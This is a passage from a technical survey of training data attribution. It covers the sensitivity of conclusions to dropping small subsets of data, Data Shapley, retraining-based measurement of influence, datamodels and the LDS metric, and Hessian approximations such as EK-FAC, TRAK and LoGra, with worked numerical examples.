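Broderick and colleagues see a reversal as a warning about applying a result elsewhere. Surveys lose people non-randomly, and a policy always applies to a population somewhat different from the one studied. If a conclusion depends on less than 1% of the sample, it may not hold even in a slightly different population. They do not recommend discarding such results, and they show that this sensitivity can arise even when the model is correct and the data contain no outliers.

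Let $\delta$ be the change needed to reverse the conclusion and $\sigma$ the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt n$. The summed scores predict that removing a share $\alpha$ of the data can reverse the conclusion when

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha.$$

$T_\alpha$ depends on the shape of the distribution of scores. It is 0.0266 for normally distributed scores and $\alpha$ = 1%, and it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With a million observations, an estimate would have to be about 27 standard errors from zero to keep its sign after the worst 1% are removed. Removing a random 1% would typically move the estimate by a tenth of a standard error.

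Konrad and Kuschnig argue in their 2025 paper that a reversed result is, by itself, a poor sign of trouble. The most influential set is the most extreme of a vast number of sets, so its influence will be large even in sound data. They therefore test whether its influence is larger than random sampling would produce. They divide the rest of the sample into blocks, find the largest influence in each, and fit a distribution designed for such maxima. In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 students changed one group's coefficient from −0.041 to +0.112, a significant result of the opposite sign, but this change was within the expected variation. The influence of six of the 506 observations in the Boston house-price data was larger than expected, and removing them shrank the crime coefficient from −0.108 to −0.035.

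These positions seem compatible because they concern different questions. The test checks whether a set's influence is abnormal for data of this kind, while Broderick and colleagues ask whether the conclusion would survive without the set. A policymaker whose population has few people like the 77 students would be little reassured to learn that their influence was normal. The test also covers only linear regression, assumes that predictors and errors are independent, and gives results that depend on estimates of rare extremes.

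### Sharing the credit: Data Shapley

Masking also makes leave-one-out effects a poor basis for paying people for data. If two people supply the same record, a buyer can truthfully tell each of them that the model would be almost as good without theirs. *Data Shapley* (2019) avoids this by averaging a contribution's effect over many subsets of the data, using a formula from game theory. Let $V(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on subset $S$ of the full data $D$, which has $n$ contributions. The value of contribution $i$ is

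$$\phi_i = \frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The formula averages the gain from adding $i$ over all subsets of each size, then averages over the sizes. The leave-one-out comparison is the single term in which $S$ contains everything else. Up to a constant factor, the formula gives the only valuation that meets three conditions: a contribution that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable contributions get equal values, and if two performance measures are added together, a contribution's value under the sum is the sum of its values under each. With the factor $1/n$, the values sum to the difference in performance between using all the data and using none.

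To see how the Shapley value treats duplicates, let the two copies of the last regression point be the contributions, keep the other four points in every fit, and let $V$ be the slope. The first copy added lowers the slope by 0.6 and the second by 0.025. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so its value is the average of the two changes, −0.3125. The two values sum to the whole change of −0.625, whereas the two leave-one-out comparisons sum to only −0.05.

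The exact calculation needs a model for every subset of the contributions, so 20 contributions require more than a million models. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) therefore develops approximations. A simple one is to add the contributions in random order, record the change in performance at each step, and average each contribution's changes over many orders.

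Shapley values divide credit fairly, which leave-one-out effects cannot do, but they don't predict what would happen if someone withdrew their data. In the example, no deletion changes the slope by 0.3125. Shapley values also count every subset size equally, so about half the weight goes to models trained on less than half the data, which may behave quite differently from the model in use. And because duplicates are treated equally, someone who copies another person's record takes half of its value.

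### Corrections for interactions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the summed estimate of the parameter change, $d_S = H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$, but allow for a curved measurement when they estimate the group's effect, $\Delta_S$:

$$\Delta_S \approx \nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top d_S+\tfrac12\,d_S^\top M d_S,$$

where $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measurement. Multiplying out the last term gives an interaction for every pair of points in the group. When the 2 and the 15 are removed from the five-number list, the summed scores predict that the squared error will fall by 2. The correction reduces the predicted fall to 1, compared with a true fall of 0.556.

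Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples and retrained the model, for six combinations of model and dataset that ranged from logistic regression to a small image network called ResNet-9. The correction raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects in every case, by as much as 0.67. It also helped with choosing data to add, because the examples with the best individual scores tend to resemble one another, and the interaction term penalises a candidate that resembles those already chosen. They selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction-following examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The average score on seven tasks was 66.9 with the correction, 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with plain influence scores.

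This correction leaves the estimate for removing both copies of the duplicated regression point at 0.026, because the slope is itself a parameter and its second derivatives are zero. Improving the estimate requires a better estimate of the parameter change. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, divide the group into clusters and give each cluster's summed contribution its own weight. They choose the weights using an approximate loss with the group's curvature subtracted. In the duplicated regression, a single weight of 24 on the summed estimate would give the exact answer.

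Choi and colleagues measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 when every prediction is exact. When 30% of the dog and fish pictures were removed, the median $R^2$ was 0.891 using one weight for the whole group and 0.945 using separate weights for two clusters. For ResNet-9 with 1% of its data removed, the median rose from 0.965 to 0.975. They compared the predictions with a reference model that a penalty keeps close to the original, so the gains may differ in a comparison with full retraining.

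## Measuring the true effect in a neural network by retraining

Judging an influence score requires knowing the true effect of removing the training example, and retraining a neural network once is not enough to measure it. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.50 on a test example, and a new run without one training example ends with a loss of 0.53. The removal may have caused the increase, but a new random seed alone might also have caused it. Separating the example's effect from this noise takes many runs.

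### Matched pairs of runs

The simplest design trains $R$ networks with the point and $R$ without it, all with different seeds, and subtracts one average loss from the other. If the loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.02 and removing the point raises the expected loss by 0.002. Reducing the standard error to half of that effect takes 800 networks of each kind, or 1,600 training runs for one data point.

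Pairing the runs can reduce this number. Each seed then serves for two runs, one with the point and one without, as in the 2,550-run experiment on GPT2-small, and the estimate is the average of the $R$ differences. Its standard error is

$$\text{se} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two losses in a pair. If seeds that give a high loss with the point also give a high loss without it, $\rho$ is close to 1 and most of the noise cancels. With $\rho$ = 0.95, the example needs 40 pairs, or 80 runs instead of 1,600.

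A high correlation requires the two runs to differ as little as possible apart from the point. They need the same starting weights, the same batches in the same order, and the same other random choices, such as which training images to flip. The removed point's place in its batch should stay empty, because filling it with the next example would change all the later batches.

A point can be removed from a batch without replacing it, either by deleting it or by setting its loss to zero. In a batch of 32, deleting the point and averaging the other 31 gradients raises the weight of each by about 3% in that step, whereas setting its loss to zero and still dividing by 32 leaves their weights unchanged. The choice should match the definition on which the score being tested is based. The number of training steps also matters, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept it the same however much data they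 removed.

A useful check is to repeat a run with the same seed and no data removed. The two results should be identical. If they differ, something other than the seed is introducing randomness. Often it is the hardware, since parallel chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

Pairing helps less when training magnifies small differences. Two runs that differ in one gradient at step 100 may be far apart by step 10,000, and $\rho$ is then close to zero. The formula then gives nearly the unpaired standard error, and only more runs will reduce it.

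### When noise hides the effect

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the effects of single images with retraining noise. They used very small datasets so that they could remove every training image in turn. One had 150 handwritten digits of three kinds from the MNIST collection, and another had 500 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For each removal, they trained networks under ten seeds and kept the last five saved versions of each, which gave 50 networks to compare with 50 trained on all the data.

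They then computed a p-value for each pair of a training image and a test image. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if removing the training image had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call an effect real. The table shows the averages over all pairs.

| Training data | Network | What varied between seeds | Average p-value |
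|---|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | Small convolutional | Starting weights | 0.331 |
| 150 digits | Small convolutional | Data order only | 0.025 |
| 150 digits | Vision transformer | Data order only | 0.786 |
| 500 photographs | Small convolutional | Starting weights | 0.692 |
| 60,000 digits | Small convolutional | Starting weights | 0.761 |

For the small network trained on 150 digits, most of the noise came from the starting weights. With those fixed, almost every training image had a consistent effect on every test image. The vision transformer, a larger pretrained network in which only a small added part was trained, was much noisier even with its starting weights fixed. On the full set of 60,000 digits, where it was feasible to test only 1,000 pairs of training and test images, the effect of a single training image was too small to distinguish from the noise.

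These averages don't give the share of pairs in which noise hid the effect. Nguyen and colleagues describe pairs with a clear effect as rare, though they found some in every setting with the small network and practically none with the transformer. If no removal had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5, so an average of 0.76 suggests that the test overstated the noise. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues gave both sets of runs the same random choices but compared every run in one set with every run in the other, which loses the benefit of pairing them.

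They conclude that people should trust attribution only for pairs whose effect is large compared with the noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues disagree about what the noise implies. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, removed single examples, and compared the results with predictions from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the steps of the training run. With one run per removal, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to zero. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, it approached 0.9, even though they had not paired the seeds. The method had therefore been predicting real effects that were hidden by the noise in single runs.

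Both positions can be right. A p-value falls as the number of runs grows, so an effect that is undetectable with ten seeds may be clear with 500. But more runs don't make the effect larger. An effect a tenth the size of the variation between seeds can be real on average and still explain very little about why a particular network behaves as it does.

### Comparing the whole spread of outcomes

Removing a data point can change the distribution of outcomes across seeds without changing their average. Suppose four seeds give losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 with the point and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 without it. The average is 0.5 both times, but removing the point makes the variance ten times as large, 0.05 instead of 0.005. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose comparing the two distributions, and call this distributional training data attribution.

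One can compare the two distributions by subtracting their means, subtracting their variances, or computing the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other. With equal numbers of runs, one computes this distance by sorting both lists of outcomes, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps. In the example, the gaps are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the distance is about 0.16.

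Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions on a network trained on handwritten digits to look for images whose removal would greatly change the variance of a measurement but barely change its mean. They found some whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance, and retraining without them confirmed this. Someone who compared only the means would have considered these images unimportant, but an engineer who wants repeatable training results might want to remove them.

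They also removed random tenths of the data and ranked the removals twice, by how much each changed the mean and by how much each changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for the digits. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% on average. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because they trained 50 networks for each removal, and a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%. Rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance agreed much better, sharing about half of their top tenths.

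Comparing distributions cannot show how removing the point would have changed a specific model. Suppose three seeds give losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with the point and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 without it. The two distributions are identical, so the distributional effect is zero by every measure. But removing the point raises the loss by 0.2 for the first seed and lowers it by 0.2 for the third.

One retraining with all the randomness fixed is enough to measure this single-model effect, which Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC estimates. With matched pairs, each difference is the effect on one model, the average difference is the average effect, and the spread of the differences shows how much the effect depends on the seed.

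### Measuring every point with the same runs

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculate that measuring how each of $n$ points affects accuracy by removing one at a time takes about $n/s^2$ training runs to reach a standard error of $s$. For 50,000 images and a standard error of 0.1, that is 5 million runs. Their random-subset scheme needs far fewer because it uses every network to estimate the effect of every point.

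They wanted to know which training images a network memorizes. They define memorization of image $i$ as

$$\text{mem}_i = P(\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with it}) - P(\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without it}).$$

A value near 1 means that the network gets the image's label right only if the image was in the training data. Replacing "correct on $i$" with "correct on test image $j$" gives the influence of $i$ on $j$. Both quantities are differences taken in the opposite order from the leave-one-out effect, so a positive value means that the training image helps.

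Feldman and Zhang estimate memorization by drawing $t$ random subsets, each with 70% of the training data, and training one network on each. For example, an image might be in 1,400 of 2,000 subsets. If 1,330 of the 1,400 networks trained with the image label it correctly, and 180 of the 600 trained without it do, its estimated memorization is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.02. The same 2,000 networks can be regrouped by whether they were trained with another image, so estimating that image's memorization requires no further training.

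If $p$ is the smaller of the shares of data inside and outside each subset, here 0.3, the expected squared error of any one estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\tfrac12 e^{-pt/16}.$$

With 2,000 networks, the typical error is at most 0.05. The formula does not depend on the number of training points, so the method is practical for large datasets. Larger subsets would bring the networks closer to one trained on all the data, but fewer networks would be trained without any given image.

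Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorized images were a mixture of mislabelled pictures and unusual but correctly labelled ones. Memorizing the correctly labelled ones helps the network classify similar rare images in the test set.

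They then looked for training images that noticeably affected the model's result on a particular test image of the same class. They required a memorization of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15, and found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session.

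When many estimates are noisy, the largest ones are often large by luck. To guard against this, Feldman and Zhang chose the 0.15 threshold by repeating the selection on CIFAR-100 with two separate sets of 2,000 networks. The two sets produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. Feldman and Zhang also retrained 100 times on CIFAR-100 without any of the training images in the selected pairs. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy.

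One shortcut is to train a single network on all the data and refit only its last layer on each subset. In one experiment, this was 720 times faster than training each network from scratch, but it found only 38 images with a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving one out when refitting the last layer had little effect.

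Because each network is trained without 30% of the data, the estimate can differ from the effect of removing a point from the whole dataset, especially when there are duplicates. Suppose a network labels a picture correctly exactly when at least one of two identical copies is in its training data. Removing one copy from the full dataset has no effect. But in the random subsets, the other copy is missing 30% of the time, so the estimated memorization of each copy is 0.3.

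### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the same kind of experiment as a regression problem. Each trained network supplies one observation. The predictors are 50,000 ones and zeros that record which training images were in its subset, and the response is the network's margin on one test image, meaning its raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. The fitted equation is

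$$g(S) = \theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i,$$

so $\theta_i$ estimates how much the presence of image $i$ adds to the margin. Each test image has its own equation, but the same networks serve for all of them.

With enough networks, an unpenalised regression would give nearly the same answer as Feldman and Zhang's difference between two averages, because whether one image is in the training set is almost unrelated to which others are. Ilyas and colleagues instead used the lasso, assuming that most training images hardly matter for a given test image. This reduced the noise so much that, with the best penalty, 10,000 networks gave more accurate predictions than 300,000 with no penalty.

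The main experiment used 300,000 networks, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. Training one took 17 seconds on a single processor, and a machine with eight processors could train about 40,000 a day. Ilyas and colleagues then drew new random halves, trained 100 networks on each, and compared the average margins with the predictions. The correlation was above 0.99, so the average result of training on a random half of the data was close to a simple sum.

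They also tested removals from the full dataset, which had not been used to fit the regression. For each test image, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in five ways, such as by similarity or coefficient size. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. They also used the equations to study how fragile predictions were. For about half of 300 randomly chosen test images, removing a specific set of at most 250 training images made networks misclassify the test image on average.

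Ilyas and colleagues do not expect a linear equation to be accurate for every possible subset of the training data. When they fitted equations to networks trained on 10%, 20% or 75% of the data, each did better on some kinds of removal and worse on others. They tested removing no fewer than ten images, so the correlation of 0.96 is not evidence of how well the equations predict the effect of removing a single image.

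### Recovering effects from fewer subsets

If only a few training points matter for a query, finding them may take far fewer subsets than there are points. Suppose exactly one of seven points, numbered 1 to 7, has an effect. Three measurements are enough to find it, each with a different group removed: {4, 5, 6, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. If the loss rises by 0.2, 0 and 0.2 respectively, the point must be 5, because only 5 is in the first and third groups but not the second.

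The answer depends on the assumption that few points matter. Effects of 0.2 each for points 1 and 4 would produce the same three measurements, but the lasso would select point 5 because that explanation has the smallest total effect. In general, if $k$ of $n$ points matter and their effects add up exactly, a suitable random design needs a number of subsets proportional to $k\ln(n/k)$. For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 617.

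Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, applied this idea to language models. Their largest experiment used 1,000 subsets of 11.4 million training examples. Training a large language model 1,000 times would still take too much compute, so they simulate the measurements. They leave the original model unchanged and learn a small adjustment for each subset that shifts the model's output according to its internal activations. They train each adjustment to improve predictions on its own subset without changing predictions on other text. They also train the adjustments so that their effects add up across subsets. To trace a query, they apply every adjustment, record the changes in loss, and use the lasso to divide these changes among the training examples.

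The method is fast, taking about ten hours to score the training data for 500 queries on a model with 1.38 billion parameters. But applying an adjustment that improves predictions on a subset is not equivalent to training a model without that subset, and sparse recovery cannot correct errors in its input measurements. Dagli and colleagues also trained the adjustments to be additive, so their additivity does not show that real removals are additive.

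The evidence for sparsity is also mixed. With the pretrained models, the lasso typically gave nonzero effects to about 55 examples per query, but it tends to return short lists whether or not the true effects are sparse. With models that Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned on instructions, it gave nonzero effects to between about 17,000 and 81,000 examples when fitted to at most 100 subsets, which is far outside the range where recovery is mathematically guaranteed.

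### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining on random subsets has also become the standard way to evaluate influence scores. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), usually credited to *TRAK* (2023), measures how well influence scores predict the results of this retraining. To compute it, one draws $M$ random subsets of the training data, trains networks on each, and records their measurement for a query. The predicted change for a subset is the sum of the influence scores of the points missing from it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes across subsets, averaged over many queries.

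Suppose four training points have influence scores of A = +0.5, B = +0.3, C = +0.1 and D = −0.2. Each score is an estimate of how much a test loss changes when that point is removed. The table compares sums of these scores with the results of retraining after four removals.

| Removed | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.8 | +1.5 | 1 | 1 |
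| A and C | +0.6 | +0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| B and D | +0.1 | −0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| C and D | −0.1 | +0.1 | 4 | 3 |

With $d_j$ for the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$, the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8.$$

Multiplying all four scores by ten would leave the LDS at 0.8, because the LDS depends only on their order. A method can therefore have a high LDS even if the changes it predicts are far too large or too small.

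Dagli and colleagues reported scores between 0.158 and 0.179 for their four pretrained models, using 256 subsets that each kept 30% of the data. The best competing method scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models. With correlations this low, all the methods ordered the subsets only a little better than chance. Retraining noise can partly explain a low LDS. If half of the variance between the measured results comes from seeds, even perfect predictions would score only about 0.7. Differences in retraining noise and subset size also make scores from different papers hard to compare. *TRAK* used 100 subsets with half the data removed, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 20 with a tenth removed and trained 50 networks on each.

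Scores can have a high LDS and still be wrong for most single points, because the points with the largest effects dominate the sums. Suppose 100 training points have effects of +10 or −10 and another 1,000 have effects of +1 or −1. If effects add up, scores that are exactly right for the 100 and zero for the rest would have an LDS of about 0.95 on random halves of the data, even though they contain no information about 91% of the points.

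When effects don't add up, the LDS can rate wrong scores above correct ones. In the example of the two identical pictures, the network succeeds if it has at least one copy. If it is trained on random halves of the data, it fails only when both copies are missing, which happens a quarter of the time. A regression on these results assigns an effect of 0.5 to each copy, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the outcomes. The true effect of removing either copy from the full dataset is zero, but scores of zero would predict no difference between any two subsets. *TRAK* describes datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts for the LDS, but in this example a datamodel gives the wrong effect for a single deletion.

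Testing the scores of single points requires removing points one at a time. A fair sample would include some points with high scores and some chosen at random. Each point would need enough matched pairs of runs that an effect of the predicted size could be distinguished from the noise.

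## Computing influence from a trained network's final weights

Researchers usually estimate a data point's effect on a large network by applying the influence function to the network's final weights (its trained parameters). This avoids retraining but requires approximating the inverse Hessian.

### From a query to a ranked list

The computation starts with a choice of what to measure. The measurement must vary smoothly with the parameters, so the log-probability of the correct answer is suitable, but whether the model answers correctly is not. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scored training text for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They measured the log-probability of a chosen completion after a chosen prompt, such as "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was".

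The next step is to compute the gradient of the measurement, $q$, and correct it for curvature by multiplying it by the inverse Hessian. The score of training example $i$ is the dot product of the corrected gradient with the example's own gradient $g_i$, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

$$s_i = (H^{-1}q)^\top g_i.$$

Sorting the scores gives the ranked list. Because $H$ is symmetric, correcting the query's gradient instead of the training gradients gives the same scores, and it requires one correction per query instead of one per training example.

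Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradient of its loss on a test example is (1, 1). The training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, so dividing each component of the gradient by the matching curvature gives a corrected gradient of (0.01, 1).

| Training example | Its gradient | Dot product without correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 0.1 |
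| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (5, −1) | 4 | −0.95 |

With the correction, B is the most helpful example and C is harmful. Without it, A seems the most helpful and B the least, even though removing A would hardly change the first parameter, because the training data as a whole tightly constrain it.

### Why the Hessian needs a substitute

Even a small language model's Hessian is too large to form or invert. GPT2-small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would fill about 60 million gigabytes, and inverting it at $10^{15}$ operations a second would take about 60 years.

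The Hessian may also have no inverse. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. With half the squared error, the loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $ab = 1$. At $a = b = 1$, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $a$ slightly and lowering $b$ by the same amount barely changes the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the matrix has no inverse. Large networks have many such directions.

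Stopping training early causes another problem. At $a = b = 0.5$, the Hessian is invertible, but its curvature is −0.25 in the direction where both parameters rise together. Dividing by this negative curvature reverses the sign of the result, so the formula predicts that both parameters would rise if the example were given less weight, even though the example is what pushes them up.

The usual substitute is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters near their trained values:

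$$G = \sum_i J_i^\top L_i J_i.$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of example $i$'s outputs with respect to the parameters, and $L_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The usual losses have no negative curvature in the outputs, so $G$ has none in the parameters. For the tiny network at $a = b = 0.5$, the curvatures of $G$ are 0.5 and 0.

Damping removes the zero curvature by adding a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $G$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two curvatures become 0.6 and 0.1, so $G+\lambda I$ has an inverse.

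Damping also changes the scores. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, show that a damping term $\lambda$ multiplies the part of a score that comes from a direction with curvature $c$ by $c/(c+\lambda)$. A direction whose curvature is ten times $\lambda$ keeps 91% of its contribution, and one whose curvature is a tenth of $\lambda$ keeps 9%. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore affect the ranking. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small network that had not finished converging. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's $\lambda$ to a tenth of that layer's average curvature.

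The substitution also changes what the formula measures. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped formula describes how a network adjusts to a change in one example's weight while staying close to its current parameters and its current outputs on the training data. This response, called the proximal Bregman response function, is a small change to the finished network rather than the result of a new training run.

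For neural networks, the damped Gauss–Newton matrix is the sensible default. The true Hessian is better for convex models, such as logistic regression, if it is small enough to invert.

### Solving for the corrected gradient step by step

The score requires only the vector $H^{-1}q$, not the whole inverse. Koh and Liang computed this vector from Hessian-vector products. Software can compute such a product for one example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without forming the Hessian.

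The conjugate gradient method, a standard solver, searches for the vector $t$ that minimises $\frac12 t^\top Ht-q^\top t$. This vector is $H^{-1}q$ if all curvatures are positive. An exact answer can take as many steps as the network has parameters, though a good approximation takes far fewer. Each step goes through the entire training set, which is slow when the dataset is large.

Koh and Liang found a stochastic method, LiSSA, significantly faster. It starts with $r_0 = q$ and repeats

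$$r_j = q+(I-H)\,r_{j-1},$$

using the Hessian of one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, at each step. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $q = 1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. For the digit classifier with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

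If any curvature is above 2, the values grow without limit, so one first scales the loss down. The values then converge slowly in directions with little curvature, taking about 229 steps to reach 90% of the answer at a curvature of 0.01. Damping helps by setting a minimum curvature, but accurate results for a network often take thousands of steps, and each new query needs a new run. *LoRIF* mentions a more recent method, ASTRA, which needs fewer steps because it starts from a structured approximation of the curvature.

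Iterative solvers are a good choice for a few queries on a small or medium-sized network. They also work with unusual layers that the structured approximations do not cover.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, uses the structure of a network's layers to make the matrix easy to invert. A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs multiplies its input vector $a$ by a $P\times M$ matrix of weights. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, the gradient for the weights is $\delta a^\top$, which has $MP$ entries but depends on only $M+P$ numbers.

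The layer's part of $G$ has an entry for every pair of weights, or $(MP)^2$ in all. K-FAC replaces it with two small matrices, the average of $aa^\top$, called $A$, and the average of $\delta\delta^\top$, called $S$. Their Kronecker product, written $A\otimes S$, replaces each entry of $A$ with a copy of $S$ multiplied by that entry. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, this might be

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad A\otimes S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\0&8&0&4\\1&0&2&0\\0&4&0&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

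The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so one inverts two 2 × 2 matrices instead of one 4 × 4 matrix. The large matrix need not be formed at all. If $V$ is the query's gradient for the layer, arranged in the same shape as the weights, the corrected gradient is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For example,

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&12\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

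The saving is much greater in a real network. One layer of GPT2-small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so it has about 2.4 million weights. Its part of $G$ has 5.6 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 10 million.

K-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output slopes. For example, a layer with a single weight might have an input of 2 and a slope of 1 half the time, and an input of 1 and a slope of 2 the other half. The weight's gradient is 2 in both cases, so the average squared gradient is 4. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input, 2.5, by the average squared slope, also 2.5, and gets 6.25.

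The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, fixes this kind of error. It keeps the principal directions of $A\otimes S$ but remeasures the curvature along each one by averaging the squared gradients in that direction. In the single-weight layer, this gives the correct value of 4. EK-FAC corrects a query's gradient by rotating it into these directions, dividing each entry by the corresponding curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotating it back.

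Grosse and colleagues adapted EK-FAC to language models, where a layer's gradient is a sum over the tokens in a sequence. They computed $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then used the full summed gradients to measure the curvatures. These gradients must come from tokens sampled from the model's predictions, because the actual next tokens give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

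EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. For the GPT2-small layer above, it stores 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the layers that process each token separately. Those layers hold most of the parameters, but the researchers may have missed influence that passes through the rest of the network.

Once the curvatures are fitted, correcting a query takes only a few matrix multiplications. Most of the remaining computation is for the training gradients, which for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it. In one, they kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which could miss influential text with different wording. In the other, they compressed hundreds of corrected query gradients to fit in memory together and compared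 each training gradient with all of them at once. This let them search at least 10 million sequences, still only a fraction of the corpus.

EK-FAC suits a study with a fixed list of queries that can share a single pass through the data, especially when accuracy matters more than speed.

### Projecting gradients into a smaller space

When new queries keep arriving, it is better to compute the training gradients once and store them. But one gradient for GPT2-small takes about half a gigabyte, so storing the gradients for 232,585 training sequences would take about 115 terabytes. Random projection shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, so each entry of the shorter vector is a randomly weighted sum of all the original entries. With enough entries, the dot product of two projected gradients is close to that of the originals, apart from a known scale factor. The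 projected Gauss–Newton matrix is also small enough to invert.

*TRAK* uses this idea for classifiers. Its measurement is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It approximates this measurement as a linear function of the parameters, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose predictors are the network's gradients. If $\phi_i$ is the projected gradient of the measurement on training example $i$, $\Phi$ is the matrix with these vectors as rows, and $\phi$ is the projected gradient for the query, the score is

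$$\tau_i = \phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The factor $1-p_i$ gives little influence to examples the network already classifies confidently. This score has the opposite sign to the leave-one-out effect, so a positive value means the training example supports the correct class. The full Newton step for logistic regression would also divide by one minus the leverage, but the paper omits this division because it made little difference in practice.

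TRAK then averages over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data. This reduces the noise from random seeds and handles duplicates better. Finally, it moves every score towards zero by a fixed threshold, stopping at zero. With a threshold of 0.1, a score of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0. TRAK is a good choice when the classifier is small enough to train several times and the question is about a typical network rather than a particular one.

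For larger models, the projection matrix itself becomes impractically large. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting the gradients of a model with 8 billion parameters to about 4,000 dimensions would require a matrix of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, reduces this to about 1 gigabyte by using two small projections for each layer, one to shorten the layer's inputs and one to shorten its output slopes. Multiplying the shortened vectors gives the projected gradient directly, so the software never computes the full one. For the GPT2-small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, shortening both sides by a factor of eight leaves a 384 × 96 matrix, which has 36,864 entries instead of 2.4 million.

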